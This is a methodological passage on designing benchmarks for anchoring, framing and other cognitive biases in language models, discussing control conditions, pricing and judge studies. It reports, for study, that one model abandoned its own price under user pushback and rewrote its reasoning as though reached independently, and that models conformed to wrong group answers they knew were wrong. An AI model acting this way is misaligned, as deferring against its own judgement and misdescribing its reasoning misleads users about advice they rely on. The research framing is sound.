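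The same limit applies to the anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues. The model estimates a quantity in both the control and the test prompt, and the test prompt first tells it to compare the quantity with a given number. This faithfully adapts the comparison procedure from psychology, but it doesn't show how models respond to numbers mentioned in passing, in earlier turns or in documents. The test prompt also adds both a number and a comparison task, so either could cause a shift in the estimate.

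The model's answer to the comparison question can itself shift its average estimate. Suppose a model estimates the river's length at 170 km without an anchor. When it is first asked whether the river is longer or shorter than 300 km, it answers "shorter" in 80 of 100 replies and still estimates 170 km. In the other 20, it answers "longer" and estimates 340 km, because its estimate has to fit that answer. The average is 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × 340 = 204 km, which could be mistaken for a moderate pull on every reply even though 80 of the 100 estimates have not moved.

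Recording the answer to the comparison would reveal this pattern. Another version could put the comparison and the estimate in separate conversations. If the shift disappeared, the effect would depend on having the comparison, or the model's answer to it, in the same conversation as the estimate. Splitting the replies by their comparison answer is less conclusive, because the model might have given high estimates in those 20 replies anyway and answered "longer" for that reason.

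### Offers in a negotiation

An anchor can also come from another party with an interest in the outcome. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations between language models and instructed the sellers to use the anchoring effect. They assessed the negotiations with one objective and one subjective measure, and report that anchoring influences language models as it does people. Jhang adds that reasoning models were less affected.

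This setting is closer to how companies might use such models than a quiz about rivers, but it makes the cause harder to identify. An opening price may indicate the lowest price the seller would accept, so a buyer has reason to consider it. The final price also depends on both sides. Suppose a seller who opens at $100 ends up selling for $88, and one who opens at $120 sells for $95. The final price has moved by 35% of the difference between the opening offers. The buyer may have valued the product more highly, but it is equally possible that the buyer's view stayed the same and the seller, having started higher, refused to go as low.

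Telling a seller to use anchoring may change its opening price, but the seller might also argue more forcefully or hold out for longer. A cleaner test would fix all the seller's messages in advance and change only the opening price. After the first offer, the researcher could also ask the buyer model, in a separate copy of the conversation, what it thinks the product is worth. If the opening price changes the final price but not this valuation, it affects the bargaining rather than the buyer's estimate.

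### When the suggestion comes

When a model sees a suggested number can matter more than who suggested it. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) collected more than 350,000 price recommendations from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. They gave each model the role of a pricing strategist and a product description that included costs. They varied the suggested price, the amount of information in the description, and whether the suggestion came from an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm. They also varied whether the suggestion came before the model's first recommendation or after it, as a challenge.

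Timing had the largest effect of the factors tested. When a suggestion came before the first recommendation, both models gave less weight to less plausible suggestions. The models differed mainly when the suggestion came after they had committed to a price. Claude often dropped its recommendation after a single follow-up and moved almost exactly to the suggested price. It also rewrote its reasons as though it had worked out the new price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini revised its prices more cautiously.

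Claude was easier to move after it had committed to a price, which suggests deference to the challenge. A preference for consistency would have made the models harder to move. Cohen and Hage-Youssef cite earlier work that found both tendencies, with models sometimes overconfident in their first answers but also giving too much weight to advice against them. A benchmark that treats all numbers from earlier turns alike would mix these cases, because a model's own earlier figure may keep it from changing its answer, while a later challenge from the user may lead it to change.

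The size of the timing effect still doesn't show which part of the challenge caused it. The abstract gives the follow-up as "Are you sure?", which expresses doubt without adding a number, but the summary of findings describes a prompt that restates the suggested price and its source. That prompt repeats the number, makes it the most recent information in the conversation and signals that someone disagrees. Claude might have responded to any of these. If "Are you sure?" alone changed the price just as often, the reversal would not require the restated number.

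Under repeated challenges, when the suggested price was far from Claude's own but still plausible, Claude's answers formed two clusters, one exactly at the suggested price and the other near its original recommendation. Very few fell between them. Suppose the original price is $50 and the suggestion is $80. If half the answers are $50 and half are $80, the average is $65, even though no answer moved halfway. A benchmark should therefore report how often the model keeps its original recommendation and how often it adopts the user's price.

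Claude also resisted some absurd prices more than others. The product cost $12 to make. After repeated pushback, Claude still resisted a suggested price of $10 in 87% of the conversations that remained unresolved, but resisted $160 in only 19%. At the less extreme low and high suggestions, the figures were 3% and 2%. Cohen and Hage-Youssef regard $10 and $160 as equally indefensible, but $10 is simpler to argue against because the company would lose money on every sale. Rejecting $160 requires a judgement about what customers would pay. GPT-5.4 Mini resisted both at similar rates, so the difference in difficulty did not affect every model this way.

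Cohen and Hage-Youssef treat the suggested price as an informational influence and the authority of its source as a social one. But authority can be informative too, since a consulting firm may know more about prices than an intern. Claude generally gave more weight to more credible sources. For GPT-5.4 Mini, credibility mattered most when the suggestion matched the model's own recommendation. When the suggestion was further from that recommendation, the suggested price itself mattered more.

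Another of their findings is harder to explain as sensible use of evidence. When they made some financial details vague or removed information about costs and target margins, the influence of the suggestions hardly changed. By the formula in the previous section, a model should give the same source more weight when it is less certain, so this result suggests that the models did not take their own uncertainty into account. The evidence is indirect, since the models may have filled in the missing details from general knowledge and been no less certain.

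Cohen and Hage-Youssef use "confirmation bias" to mean reinforcing whatever the prompt assumes. In their design, anchoring and deference to authority both contribute to this behaviour. The separate effects of price, source and timing matter more than the name, because readers can compare them with results from other studies whatever those studies call the bias.

Similar questions arise with cues in documents, even when no user is pressing for an answer. For example, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines models that see an earlier score for the work they are grading. A model may treat a number in a file as background, as evidence or as the result it should reproduce, depending on how the prompt describes the file's purpose.

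### Two models with the same average

Combining all pathways into one score can hide such differences. The table shows hypothetical anchoring indices for two models. In every case, the prompt presents the anchor as irrelevant.

| Pathway | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison question | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Passing mention | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Earlier turn | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| User's suggestion | 0.10 | 0.45 |
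| Document | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.30** |

Models A and B have similar overall averages, but which one a company should choose depends on the job. Model A would be better for an assistant that reads reports and answers staff who often propose figures of their own, because its average on the two pathways that matter most for this job is 0.075, compared with 0.525 for Model B. Model B would be better for a quiz program that asks whether each quantity is above or below some number.

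The average also depends on how many items the benchmark has for each pathway. If 60 of 100 items use comparison questions and each of the other pathways has 10, Model A scores 0.45 and Model B scores 0.175, so Model B looks less biased. If 60 items use documents instead, the scores are reversed. A reader who saw only the final scores could not tell that the ranking depended on the mix of items.

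Averaging across pathways can also hide effects in opposite directions. Some models may move away from an anchor on one pathway and towards it on another. If the indices are −0.20 and 0.20, the average is 0, the same as for a model that ignores anchors completely. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying the model family, system prompt, distance of the anchor, method of delivery, question content and treatment of outliers. The indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

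With that many versions, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by selecting the right ones. Vaccaro points out that even an apparently careful claim, such as a consistent effect in three model families, could come from selecting a small part of the results. Researchers should therefore choose the pathways before they see the results and report all of them. The range alone doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the method of delivery, because five other features also changed.

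A single average is easy to compare, and it is more precise than estimates for separate pathways when each has only a fifth of the data. Running more prompts would make the separate estimates more precise, and this is affordable for most benchmarks. Five pathways with two relevance conditions and two anchors give 20 anchored versions of each item, and a separate control for each pathway brings the total to 25. For 50 items and 10 replies per version, that makes 12,500 prompts, a small fraction of the number in the pricing study.

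An average is reasonable when it has a stated purpose. If a company knows that 70% of the numbers its assistant receives come from documents and 30% from users, it can weight the indices accordingly. Model A would then score 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065, and Model B 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.555. The company should still see the separate figures, because the mixture may change and a harmful pathway may deserve more weight than its frequency gives it.

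### Prompt pathways and internal circuits

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman use "pathways" to mean routes inside the model rather than in the prompt, and look for the components that carry an anchor's influence. A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour. A comparison question and a passing mention are different prompt pathways, but they might affect the answer through the same circuit, and two prompts that look alike might depend on different circuits.

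An intermediate approach is to measure what each part of the prompt contributes. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this for six open-source models. Instead of relying only on the answers, he examined the probabilities that the models assigned to a set of possible answers. He then divided the prompt into fields and calculated each field's Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory. To calculate it for the anchor, one takes every combination of the other fields, with and without the anchor, and averages the change that the anchor makes:

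Banzhaf value = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum of [*v*(*S* with the anchor) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of fields, *S* is any combination of the fields other than the anchor, and *v* is the logarithm of the probability of the answer under study. The sum covers all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations.

Suppose an invented prompt has three fields: the anchor, the question and some background. Adding the anchor changes the log-probability of a high answer by 0 when neither other field is present, by 0.1 with the question alone, by −0.1 with the background alone, and by 0.8 with both. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average of these four changes, 0.2. But its effect in the full prompt is 0.8, which makes the high answer about 2.2 times as probable.

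This example shows one way an anchor can have a strong effect on answers even though the anchor field's contribution is small. Valencia-Clavijo found mostly positive anchoring effects in the models' behaviour, but the contributions varied between prompts. He concluded that anchoring in the answers does not necessarily imply a stronger contribution from the anchor. A low Banzhaf value therefore does not prove that the anchor is harmless. Three of the four combinations in the example are incomplete prompts that no user would send.

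Circuit studies go further by intervening inside the model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites one established technique, activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, records the activations (the numbers the model's components compute) from one run, and inserts some of them into the other. If the answer changes, the replaced activations carry information that affects it.

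For the question with a true answer of 27 days, suppose the model answers 22 days after the low anchor of 15 and 36 days after the high anchor of 49. The researcher reruns the low-anchor prompt but replaces one component's activations with those from the high-anchor run. If the answer rises to 29 days, the replacement has reproduced half of the difference between the two answers, since (29 − 22)/(36 − 22) = 0.5. Repeating this for other components shows which replacements have the largest effects. The shares need not add up to 100%, because components can duplicate or counteract one another.

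Benchmark designers could use the same method to compare prompt pathways. They could look for components that transmit the anchor's influence after a comparison question, disable any they find, and check whether a passing mention still moves the answer. If it does, the passing mention must affect the answer in some other way. They could also compare random anchors with anchors from a reference source. If patching the same components changed the answer equally in both cases, this would suggest that the model passes on the number in much the same way whatever its source. These results would not show whether the shift is an error, because that depends on how good the number was as evidence.

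In models that reason before answering, a cue's influence can also grow during the reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Its "anchors" are sentences in the model's reasoning rather than numbers in the prompt. At these sentences the model committed itself to agreeing with the user, and removing them made a correct answer more likely. Sycophancy built up gradually as the model wrote, and the prompt alone did not determine it.

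The same may be true of a user's suggestion of 300 km. A model could doubt the figure at first, then write a sentence accepting it and continue from there. A benchmark that records only the final answer would count this as one shift caused by one suggestion. If the reasoning is available, researchers can remove the sentence that accepts the figure and let the model continue, to test whether the answer depended on it. Activation patching requires access to the model's internal computations, which companies usually don't provide if they offer their models only through an online interface. For those models, outside researchers have to rely mainly on changing the prompt and the conversation.

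## Building the control conditions

Changing a prompt usually alters more than the designer intended. Comparing two prompts shows the combined effect of all their differences, so the choice of control condition determines what a result means. The table gives six invented versions of the river question, each of which ends by asking how long the river is.

| Version | Text before the final question |
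|---|---|
| No cue | None |
| High anchor | "A random-number generator produced 300. Is the river longer or shorter than 300 km?" |
| Low anchor | "A random-number generator produced 133. Is the river longer or shorter than 133 km?" |
| No number | "A random-number generator produced a number. Is the river longer or shorter than most rivers?" |
| Unrelated object | "A random-number generator produced 300. Does a typical novel have more or fewer than 300 pages?" |
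| Positive control | "A survey team measured the river and got 300 km. Is the river longer or shorter than 300 km?" |

### A cue against no cue

The simplest comparison is between a prompt that contains a trigger, such as an irrelevant anchor or a striking anecdote, and a version that leaves it out. *CogBias* (2026) builds its items this way and attributes any difference in the answers to the trigger.

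That is safe if the trigger is the only thing that changed, but adding an anchor usually changes other parts of the prompt too. The high-anchor prompt in the table adds two sentences, mentions a random-number generator, gives the number twice and asks an extra question. Any of these could change the estimate.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* presents each question in two messages. The first message asks, for example, how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the number is higher or lower than 2500. The model must reply only "Higher" or "Lower". The second message repeats the question and asks for a figure. If a control asks the question only once, the comparison mixes the effect of the anchor with the effects of receiving the question twice and of having an earlier reply in the conversation.

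Comparing prompts with and without a cue measures the total effect of everything the cue adds. A company needs that total if it wants to know what happens when its staff paste an old estimate into a prompt. The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect is due to the number itself.

### A high anchor against a low anchor

Valencia-Clavijo uses a fixed template of three sentences and changes only the anchor number. Both versions have the same length, wording and task, so a difference in the model's answers must come from the value of the anchor. He also shifts the pair of anchors along the scale, from 10 and 65 up to 35 and 90, always 55 points apart, which makes the results less dependent on one famous pair of numbers.

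Small differences can remain even in a fixed template. A model might take a round number like 300 for a rough guess and 133 for a measurement. Designers can choose anchors that are equally round and have the same number of digits. Jhang rounded both anchors to a precision fixed in advance for each item.

The main limit of this comparison is that it can't show which anchor did the pulling. Suppose the average estimate is 200 km after the high anchor and 170 km after the low one. The anchoring index is 30/167, or about 0.18, whatever the model would have answered without an anchor. But that missing answer changes the interpretation:

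- If it is 170 km, only the high anchor moved the estimate.
- If it is 200 km, only the low anchor did.
- If it is 185 km, both anchors pulled equally.
- If it is 150 km, both prompts raised the estimate, even though one anchor was below it.

In the last case, something the two prompts share, such as the comparison question, may have raised both estimates. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes this shared effect. To measure it, a designer needs a third condition, and the no-cue prompt is a poor choice because it lacks the comparison question as well as the cue.

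### Removing the number or attaching it to something else

The no-number prompt is a better baseline because it keeps the generator and a comparison question. Comparing it with the high-anchor prompt therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of the number. The match is imperfect because the question still needs a point of comparison, and "most rivers" may suggest a length of its own. A designer could drop the comparison from both prompts and contrast "produced 300" with "produced a number". Those prompts match almost perfectly, but they test a passing mention of the number, which may have a weaker effect than a direct comparison.

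Labels need a similar control. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to choose between two summaries of a document, one written by a language model and one by older software. The summaries stayed the same while the labels changed. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or a placebo badge that looked credible but carried no information. In a fifth condition, they saw swapped labels first and the true ones afterwards.

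Comparing true labels with swapped ones keeps the amount and kind of text the same, as does comparing a high anchor with a low one. Comparing the placebo with no labels shows whether the mere presence of a badge changes the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues report that judges fitted their decisions or explanations to both the labels and the placebo. Without the placebo, a researcher could have attributed the whole effect to the labels' content. But a placebo has to carry no information, and a judge may take a credible-looking badge as a sign of quality.

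The prompt about the novel keeps the number and the comparison but removes their connection to the river. If 300 pages shifts the estimate of the river's length as much as 300 km does, the number alone is enough to cause the shift. If only 300 km shifts the estimate, the connection matters.

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* tested whether an unrelated number in computer code would anchor GPT-3's answers. One line of code set a variable to the number, and on the next line GPT-3 had to give the length of a string of 40 to 60 characters. The number was between 10 and 29 in half of the 840 queries and between 71 and 90 in the other half. The researchers found no anchoring. Their result applies to a number that merely appears nearby, and asking GPT-3 to compare the string's length with the number might have had a different effect. One experiment can include both kinds of anchor, as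 Vaccaro's did by testing comparative, embedded and incidental anchors on the same questions.

### Neutral wording

Some cues can't simply be removed. In the disease scenario, the control still has to describe the programmes, but without favouring either frame. It could state that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die. Comparing each frame with this version would show whether the saving frame, the dying frame, or both shifted the model's preference.

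Removing a user's remark also changes the conversation. To deal with this, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) used three conditions in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*: the model received a decision problem with no earlier remark, after a neutral remark, or after a remark that expressed a cognitive bias. They took the problems from the battery by Malberg and colleagues and tested nine biases in eight models.

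In every condition, they measured how much a bias-inducing feature of the problem changed the model's decision, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. They call the change in this score from no remark to a neutral remark the presence effect, and the change from a neutral to a biased remark the content effect. The table shows their results for three of the models. Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

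| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Claude-3.5-Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias with no remark | 0.350 | 0.378 | 0.393 |
| Bias after a neutral remark | 0.436 | 0.397 | 0.293 |
| Bias after a biased remark | 0.401 | 0.378 | 0.330 |
| Presence effect | +0.086 | +0.019 | −0.101 |
| Content effect | −0.035 | −0.020 | +0.037 |
| Total change | +0.051 | 0.000 | −0.064 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the neutral remark raised the bias score by more than the total change, and the biased content then lowered it. Without the neutral condition, one would conclude that biased remarks make the model more biased. For GPT-4o, the two effects cancelled out, so a study with only two conditions would have found no effect. For Claude-3.5-Haiku, the biased content increased the bias, but the total change was negative.

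The presence effect was statistically significant in all eight models and positive in seven, but the conditions differed in more than the presence of a remark. With no remark, the model received the whole problem in one message. In the other conditions, it received the situation and the remark, wrote a reply, and then received the rest of the problem. Dividing the problem or adding the model's own reply could have changed its decision. A fourth condition, with the same division and a reply but no remark, would help separate these causes.

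A presence effect measured for one bias also can't be assumed to be the same size for another. The effect was above 0.08 for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, and close to zero for anchoring.

### Positive controls

The controls so far help explain a shift in the answers, but when there is no shift, it helps to have a positive control, a cue that should move the answer. It checks that the test can detect a response at all. In the code experiment, GPT-3 may have ignored the variable, or its answers might not have responded to anything in that position. Lou and Sun faced a similar uncertainty when they found no significant anchoring on their eight questions with an irrelevant first hint. They suggested that random variation in the answers had overwhelmed any effect.

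In the river example, the survey team's measurement is the positive control. If the estimate moves towards 300 km after the survey but not after the random draw, we have better reason to think the model read the randomly drawn number and disregarded it. Jhang's independent adviser was the positive control in the experiment on defaults.

A positive control should resemble the test cue in position, length and form. If the survey result came in the last sentence and the random number in the first, a response to the survey would not show that the model responds to numbers in the first sentence. The item also has to leave the model some uncertainty about the answer, or the model can reasonably ignore the survey.

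A test that detects a control's large effect may still miss a small one. For example, if a survey moves the estimate by 100 km and the test detects it, the test could still miss a shift of 5 km. The designer can add a weaker source, such as a tourist's rough guess, whose effect should be closer to the smallest one the benchmark needs to find.

Valencia-Clavijo uses the term "positive control" differently, for a repeat of the wheel-of-fortune question about the United Nations that tested whether his method would reproduce a famous result. He left it out of his overall scores because the experiment might have been in the models' training data. A failure to reproduce the result could mean either that the method was faulty or that the model didn't have the bias. A cue that *should* change the answer is more useful for interpreting a null result, because even an unbiased model should respond to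 it.

### Earlier scores in model judges

Developers often use one language model to score the output of another, and the judge may see a score from an earlier round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, a study from the communications company Infobip, tested how these earlier scores affect eight models. It used 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Each task had one fixed answer, which the judge scored from 0 to 5, with 4.0 or more counting as acceptance.

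The study had three conditions:

- **C0, no metadata:** the judge received the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- **C1, revision framing:** the prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- **C2, full metadata:** the prompt gave an attempt number from 1 to 4, the note about revision and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 3.99, so it was unrelated to the quality of the answer. They used four temperatures and made 100 calls for each combination of model, task, condition and temperature, 192,000 in total. Full metadata lowered the average score relative to C0 in all eight models, by 0.009 to 0.706 points. In seven of them, the 95% interval for the change was entirely below zero.

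This shows that the judges' scores depended on the record, but the judges did not necessarily make an error. The prompt presented the random score as a genuine earlier evaluation, and such evaluations can be informative. The researchers therefore make a claim only about whether the judgements were independent.

C1 and C2 both describe the answer as a revision, but C2 adds the attempt number as well as the prior score, and it changes the layout of the metadata. "Attempt: 4" suggests that three earlier versions failed, which could lower the new score by itself. The researchers therefore interpret C2 minus C1 as the additional effect of the full metadata rather than the prior score alone, and they call for a matched template containing an irrelevant number.

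An invented case shows what the matched template would add. Suppose a judge uses a scale from 0 to 10 and gives these average scores:

| Condition | Metadata | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | None | 7.0 |
| C1 | "This is a revision" | 6.7 |
| Matched template | "Attempt: 2 (This is a revision). Batch number: 5" | 6.5 |
| C2 | "Attempt: 2 (This is a revision). Prior score: 5" | 6.3 |

The total shift from C0 to C2 is −0.7, of which −0.3 comes with the revision framing. Without the matched template, we would know only that the other −0.4 comes with the rest of the metadata. The template shows that −0.2 of this also appears when the 5 is only a batch number, and that the remaining −0.2 appears when the 5 is a prior score.

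To test the effect of giving the judge a prior score, a designer could add a version of the prompt with the line "Prior score: not available". To test whether the value matters, the designer could compare a prior score of 3 with one of 6. The measured effects also depend on the order in which details are added to the prompt. For example, a prior score might have a different effect in a prompt that doesn't mention a revision.

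On one creative-writing task in the study, the value of the prior score hardly seemed to matter. GPT-4.1 gave average scores of 5.00 in C0, 4.80 in C1 and 4.358 in C2. The probability that its new score began with a 4 barely changed across prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9. A benchmark that compared only high and low prior scores might have found almost no effect, even though the full metadata lowered the average by 0.64 points.

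On a summarisation task, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the metadata seemed to work when the researchers compared high with low prior scores, but not when they compared full metadata (C2) with none (C0). Without the warning, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for every extra point in the prior score. With the warning, this relationship almost disappeared. However, the total shift from C0 to C2 was −0.46 with the warning and −0.43 without it.

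The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 222 decisions that an earlier classifier had got wrong when checking whether marketing messages complied with the rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them with no metadata, 23.0% with revision framing and 11.3% when the metadata included the earlier wrong label. Revision framing therefore can't explain the fall in corrections, but the other changes to the template might still account for part of it.

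### Matching the reasoning with Prolog

Long scenarios are harder to match because an edit intended to add a cue can also change the problem. Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, used a programming language to check for such changes. Their benchmark, PROBE-SWE, contains about 2,400 pairs of software-engineering dilemmas covering eight biases. In both versions of a dilemma, the model chooses between the same two options, but the biased version adds wording that favours the worse one.

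A language model wrote new pairs based on handwritten examples. It then translated both versions in each pair into Prolog, a programming language in which the computer derives conclusions from facts and rules. Both programs used the same file of rules about good engineering practice. The benchmark kept a pair only if the two programs chose the same option, with the same number of inference steps and the same number of points at which Prolog had alternatives to explore.

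Other filters checked that the two texts were similar and that translating the program back into English gave something close to the original dilemma. The model also had to choose the same option as Prolog in at least four out of five runs. The three models that generated the benchmark discarded 14,849 dilemmas, including 5,283 that failed the check on logic, so telling a model to change only the biased wording evidently didn't ensure that the dilemmas would pass.

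Three experts then examined a sample of 120 dilemmas. By majority vote, they judged that the two versions described the same task in 99% of cases, that only the biased version favoured the wrong option in 98%, and that the Prolog program was faithful to the text in 88%. In the main test, models changed their decision least often for anchoring, on an average of 5.9% of pairs, and most often for hindsight bias (the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known), on an average of 35.3%.

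If the translations are faithful, the formal check shows that a changed decision can't be due to the biased version requiring a different conclusion or a longer derivation. The step counts also measure difficulty. For confirmation bias, the share of changed decisions was about 34 percentage points higher in the most complex group of dilemmas than in the simplest, while for hindsight bias it was about 17 points lower.

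The Prolog check ignores length, tone and emphasis, so it does not equalise the wording. In the 16 handwritten pairs, the biased versions averaged 106 words and the unbiased ones 93. These pairs also use different kinds of control. An anchoring pair about estimating time compares a cue with no cue, because the unbiased version has no reference point. In the bandwagon pairs, the unbiased version replaces pressure from someone senior with a less influential source, which is closer to neutral wording.

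A cue can also carry information that the rules omit. In one confirmation-bias pair, only the biased version mentions that a simple testing strategy has always worked well for the developer. If no rule refers to past success, adding this detail can't change Prolog's decision or its number of steps. But past success is some evidence that a strategy works, so a sensible adviser might consider it. The formal match shows only that the cue is irrelevant under the chosen rules, and the designer still has to justify those rules.

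The check also does not remove random variation in the model's decisions. If a model gives its less common answer 3% of the time on each version, independently and regardless of the cue, its two answers will differ in 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% of pairs, almost the same as the average for anchoring. Running the unbiased version twice would show how often decisions change without any cue. Comparing it with a second unbiased version that has extra words favouring neither option would show how often they change after a harmless edit.

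### Checking a pair before running it

A designer can find many of these problems by placing the two prompts side by side and marking every difference. In the high-anchor and no-cue prompts about the river, the designer would mark the generator, both mentions of 300, the unit, the comparison question and the extra answer it requires. Every marked item except the cue should either come out of the test prompt or go into the control. Counting the words, numbers, questions, conversational turns and requested answers in each version also helps, because differences in these are easy to overlook in a long scenario.

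The designer next checks whether both versions support the same answer. For a logic or probability problem, the designer can solve each version separately, by hand or with a program. For an estimate, a colleague can list what each prompt reveals about the quantity. If the list for one version of the river question includes "someone measured it", the pair doesn't test the effect of an irrelevant number.

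People who don't know the purpose of the pair should then read both versions. Weerasekara and colleagues screened their users' remarks with a jury of three language models. The jurors rated how strongly a remark expressed the intended bias, how clearly that bias stood out from others, and how natural the remark sounded. They also identified the bias without being told what it was. One juror, Claude-3.5-Haiku, was also being tested, so a remark might have passed partly because the bias was easy for that model to recognise. Using human readers or models outside the test avoids this overlap. They should check the control too, since a supposedly neutral phrase such as "most rivers" may contain a cue.

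Finally, the designer can write down what a difference between the two prompts would mean, and ask a colleague to find another explanation using only the text. For example, the designer might write, "If the estimate is higher after 300 than after 133, the value of the number raised it." The colleague might reply that 133 could have lowered the estimate instead. The designer then has to add a baseline or claim only that the two numbers had different effects.

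## Choosing the questions

Almost any model will answer that a leap year has 366 days, whatever random number it is given first as an anchor. If the question is about a river the designer invented, the anchor may be the only number the model has to go on. An anchoring index near 0 on the first question and near 1 on the second would reflect the choice of questions more than the model's susceptibility to anchoring.

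### What the model already knows

We have already seen this pattern in PsyAgentBench, a benchmark by Bose that re-runs classic psychology experiments on language models. The median index for gpt-oss-120b was 0 on general-knowledge questions and about 1 on invented quantities. The comparable figure for people is about 0.49, because people often know something about the answer and still lean towards the anchor.

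Neither result settles how prone the model is to anchoring. On the known facts, a model that follows any number when unsure gives the same answers as one that never does. On the invented quantities, following the only available number may be reasonable, as we saw earlier. A median of 0 is also possible even if the anchor moved nearly half of the answers.

Questions between these extremes are more informative. Bose suggests items with graded knowledge but has not yet run them. One way to build them is to invent a river and control what the model is told about it, for example that it was picked at random from a region where two-thirds of rivers are between 114 and 254 km long. The table applies the earlier formula to five such prompts, with the same guidebook, whose figures have an SD of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale.

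| What the prompt reveals about the river | Right weight on the guidebook | Right weight on a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 170 km long | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds of similar rivers are 139–208 km | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two-thirds of similar rivers are 114–254 km | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two-thirds of similar rivers are 76–378 km | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nothing | Close to 1 | 0 |

A good reasoner looks the same as a model that ignores all guidebooks in the first row, and is hard to tell from a model that copies every guidebook in the last. The middle row separates all three, with weights of 0.5 for the good reasoner, 0 for the model that ignores guidebooks and 1 for the model that copies them. It also gives the model a sensible alternative to the random draw, so following the draw is harder to excuse.

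A benchmark also needs questions about real facts, because a model may treat information in the prompt differently from what it learned in training. The designer can ask each of these questions many times without an anchor and sort them by how often the model answers correctly, though accuracy may be the wrong thing to sort by.

### Confidence and accuracy

When a model is certain of a wrong answer, an anchor may have as little effect as it would on a correct one. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether confidence or accuracy better predicts resistance to anchors. They gave six small open models from the Llama and Qwen families 50 factual questions from earlier studies with people.

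One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The test prompts put an anchor before it, such as "The slot machine stopped on 64" or "The slot machine stopped on 79". Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability that each model gave to nine fixed answers, from 64 to 79 in this case, instead of collecting written answers. They defined confidence as the highest of the nine probabilities when the prompt had no anchor, and measured accuracy by how far the model's average answer was from the correct one.

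They measured susceptibility as the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moved when the anchor appeared. Suppose there were three possible answers instead of nine, and a model gave them 60%, 30% and 10% without an anchor and 40%, 30% and 30% with one. The first answer would lose 20 percentage points and the third would gain 20, so the distance would be 0.2.

Across all six models, a one-SD increase in confidence went with a decrease of about 0.04 in this distance. Accuracy had no clear relationship with the distance once Owusu and Feldman accounted for confidence. The main results held when they expanded the set to 99 questions. The link with confidence was stronger in instruction-tuned models and in models trained to imitate a reasoning model than in models without such training.

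The total variation distance ignores direction, which makes the result harder to interpret. Overall, about 82% of shifts were towards the anchor, but for low anchors the figure was only 64% in the instruction-tuned Llama model and 50% in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, no better than chance. Owusu and Feldman acknowledge that in such cases the measure may reflect general instability. The control prompt also had no slot machine, so confident models may simply have been less sensitive to any extra sentence.

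They also ran a separate regression for each model, adjusting for each question. As they describe them, these regressions can't isolate the role of confidence. A model's confidence in its unanchored answer is the same whether the anchor that follows is high or low, so adjusting for the question already accounts for it. The results for all the models together don't have this problem.

Benchmark designers should check a model's confidence as well as its correctness. Removing only the questions that the model answers correctly may leave many that it gets wrong with confidence, and its answers to these hardly move. Such questions lower the average index and may be more common for one model than for another.

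### Textbook experiments and new ones

A question can also be unsuitable because the model has read about the experiment it comes from. Bose designed PsyAgentBench to detect this by varying the content and the instructions. The content was either the textbook version of an experiment or a new version with the same structure. The instructions either named the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presented it as a routine task.

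In Solomon Asch's original experiment, people judged which of three lines matched a reference line after hearing several people who were working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on about 37% of such trials, although the right answer was obvious. Bose's version replaces the lines with strings of symbols, and five scripted participants write a wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies.

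The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b with no assigned personality. The conformity row shows the share of wrong group answers that the model adopted. The framing and sunk-cost rows show differences in how often the model chose an option.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | New, unnamed | New, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | about 0.37 | 0.000 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.392 |
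| Anchoring (median index) | about 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 |
| Framing | about 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 |
| Sunk cost | about 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Naming the experiment in the prompt raised the model's conformity from 0% to 83.3% on the textbook version. In some replies the model stated the correct answer and then said it would follow the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. Bose also tested two Llama models, which conformed in less than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

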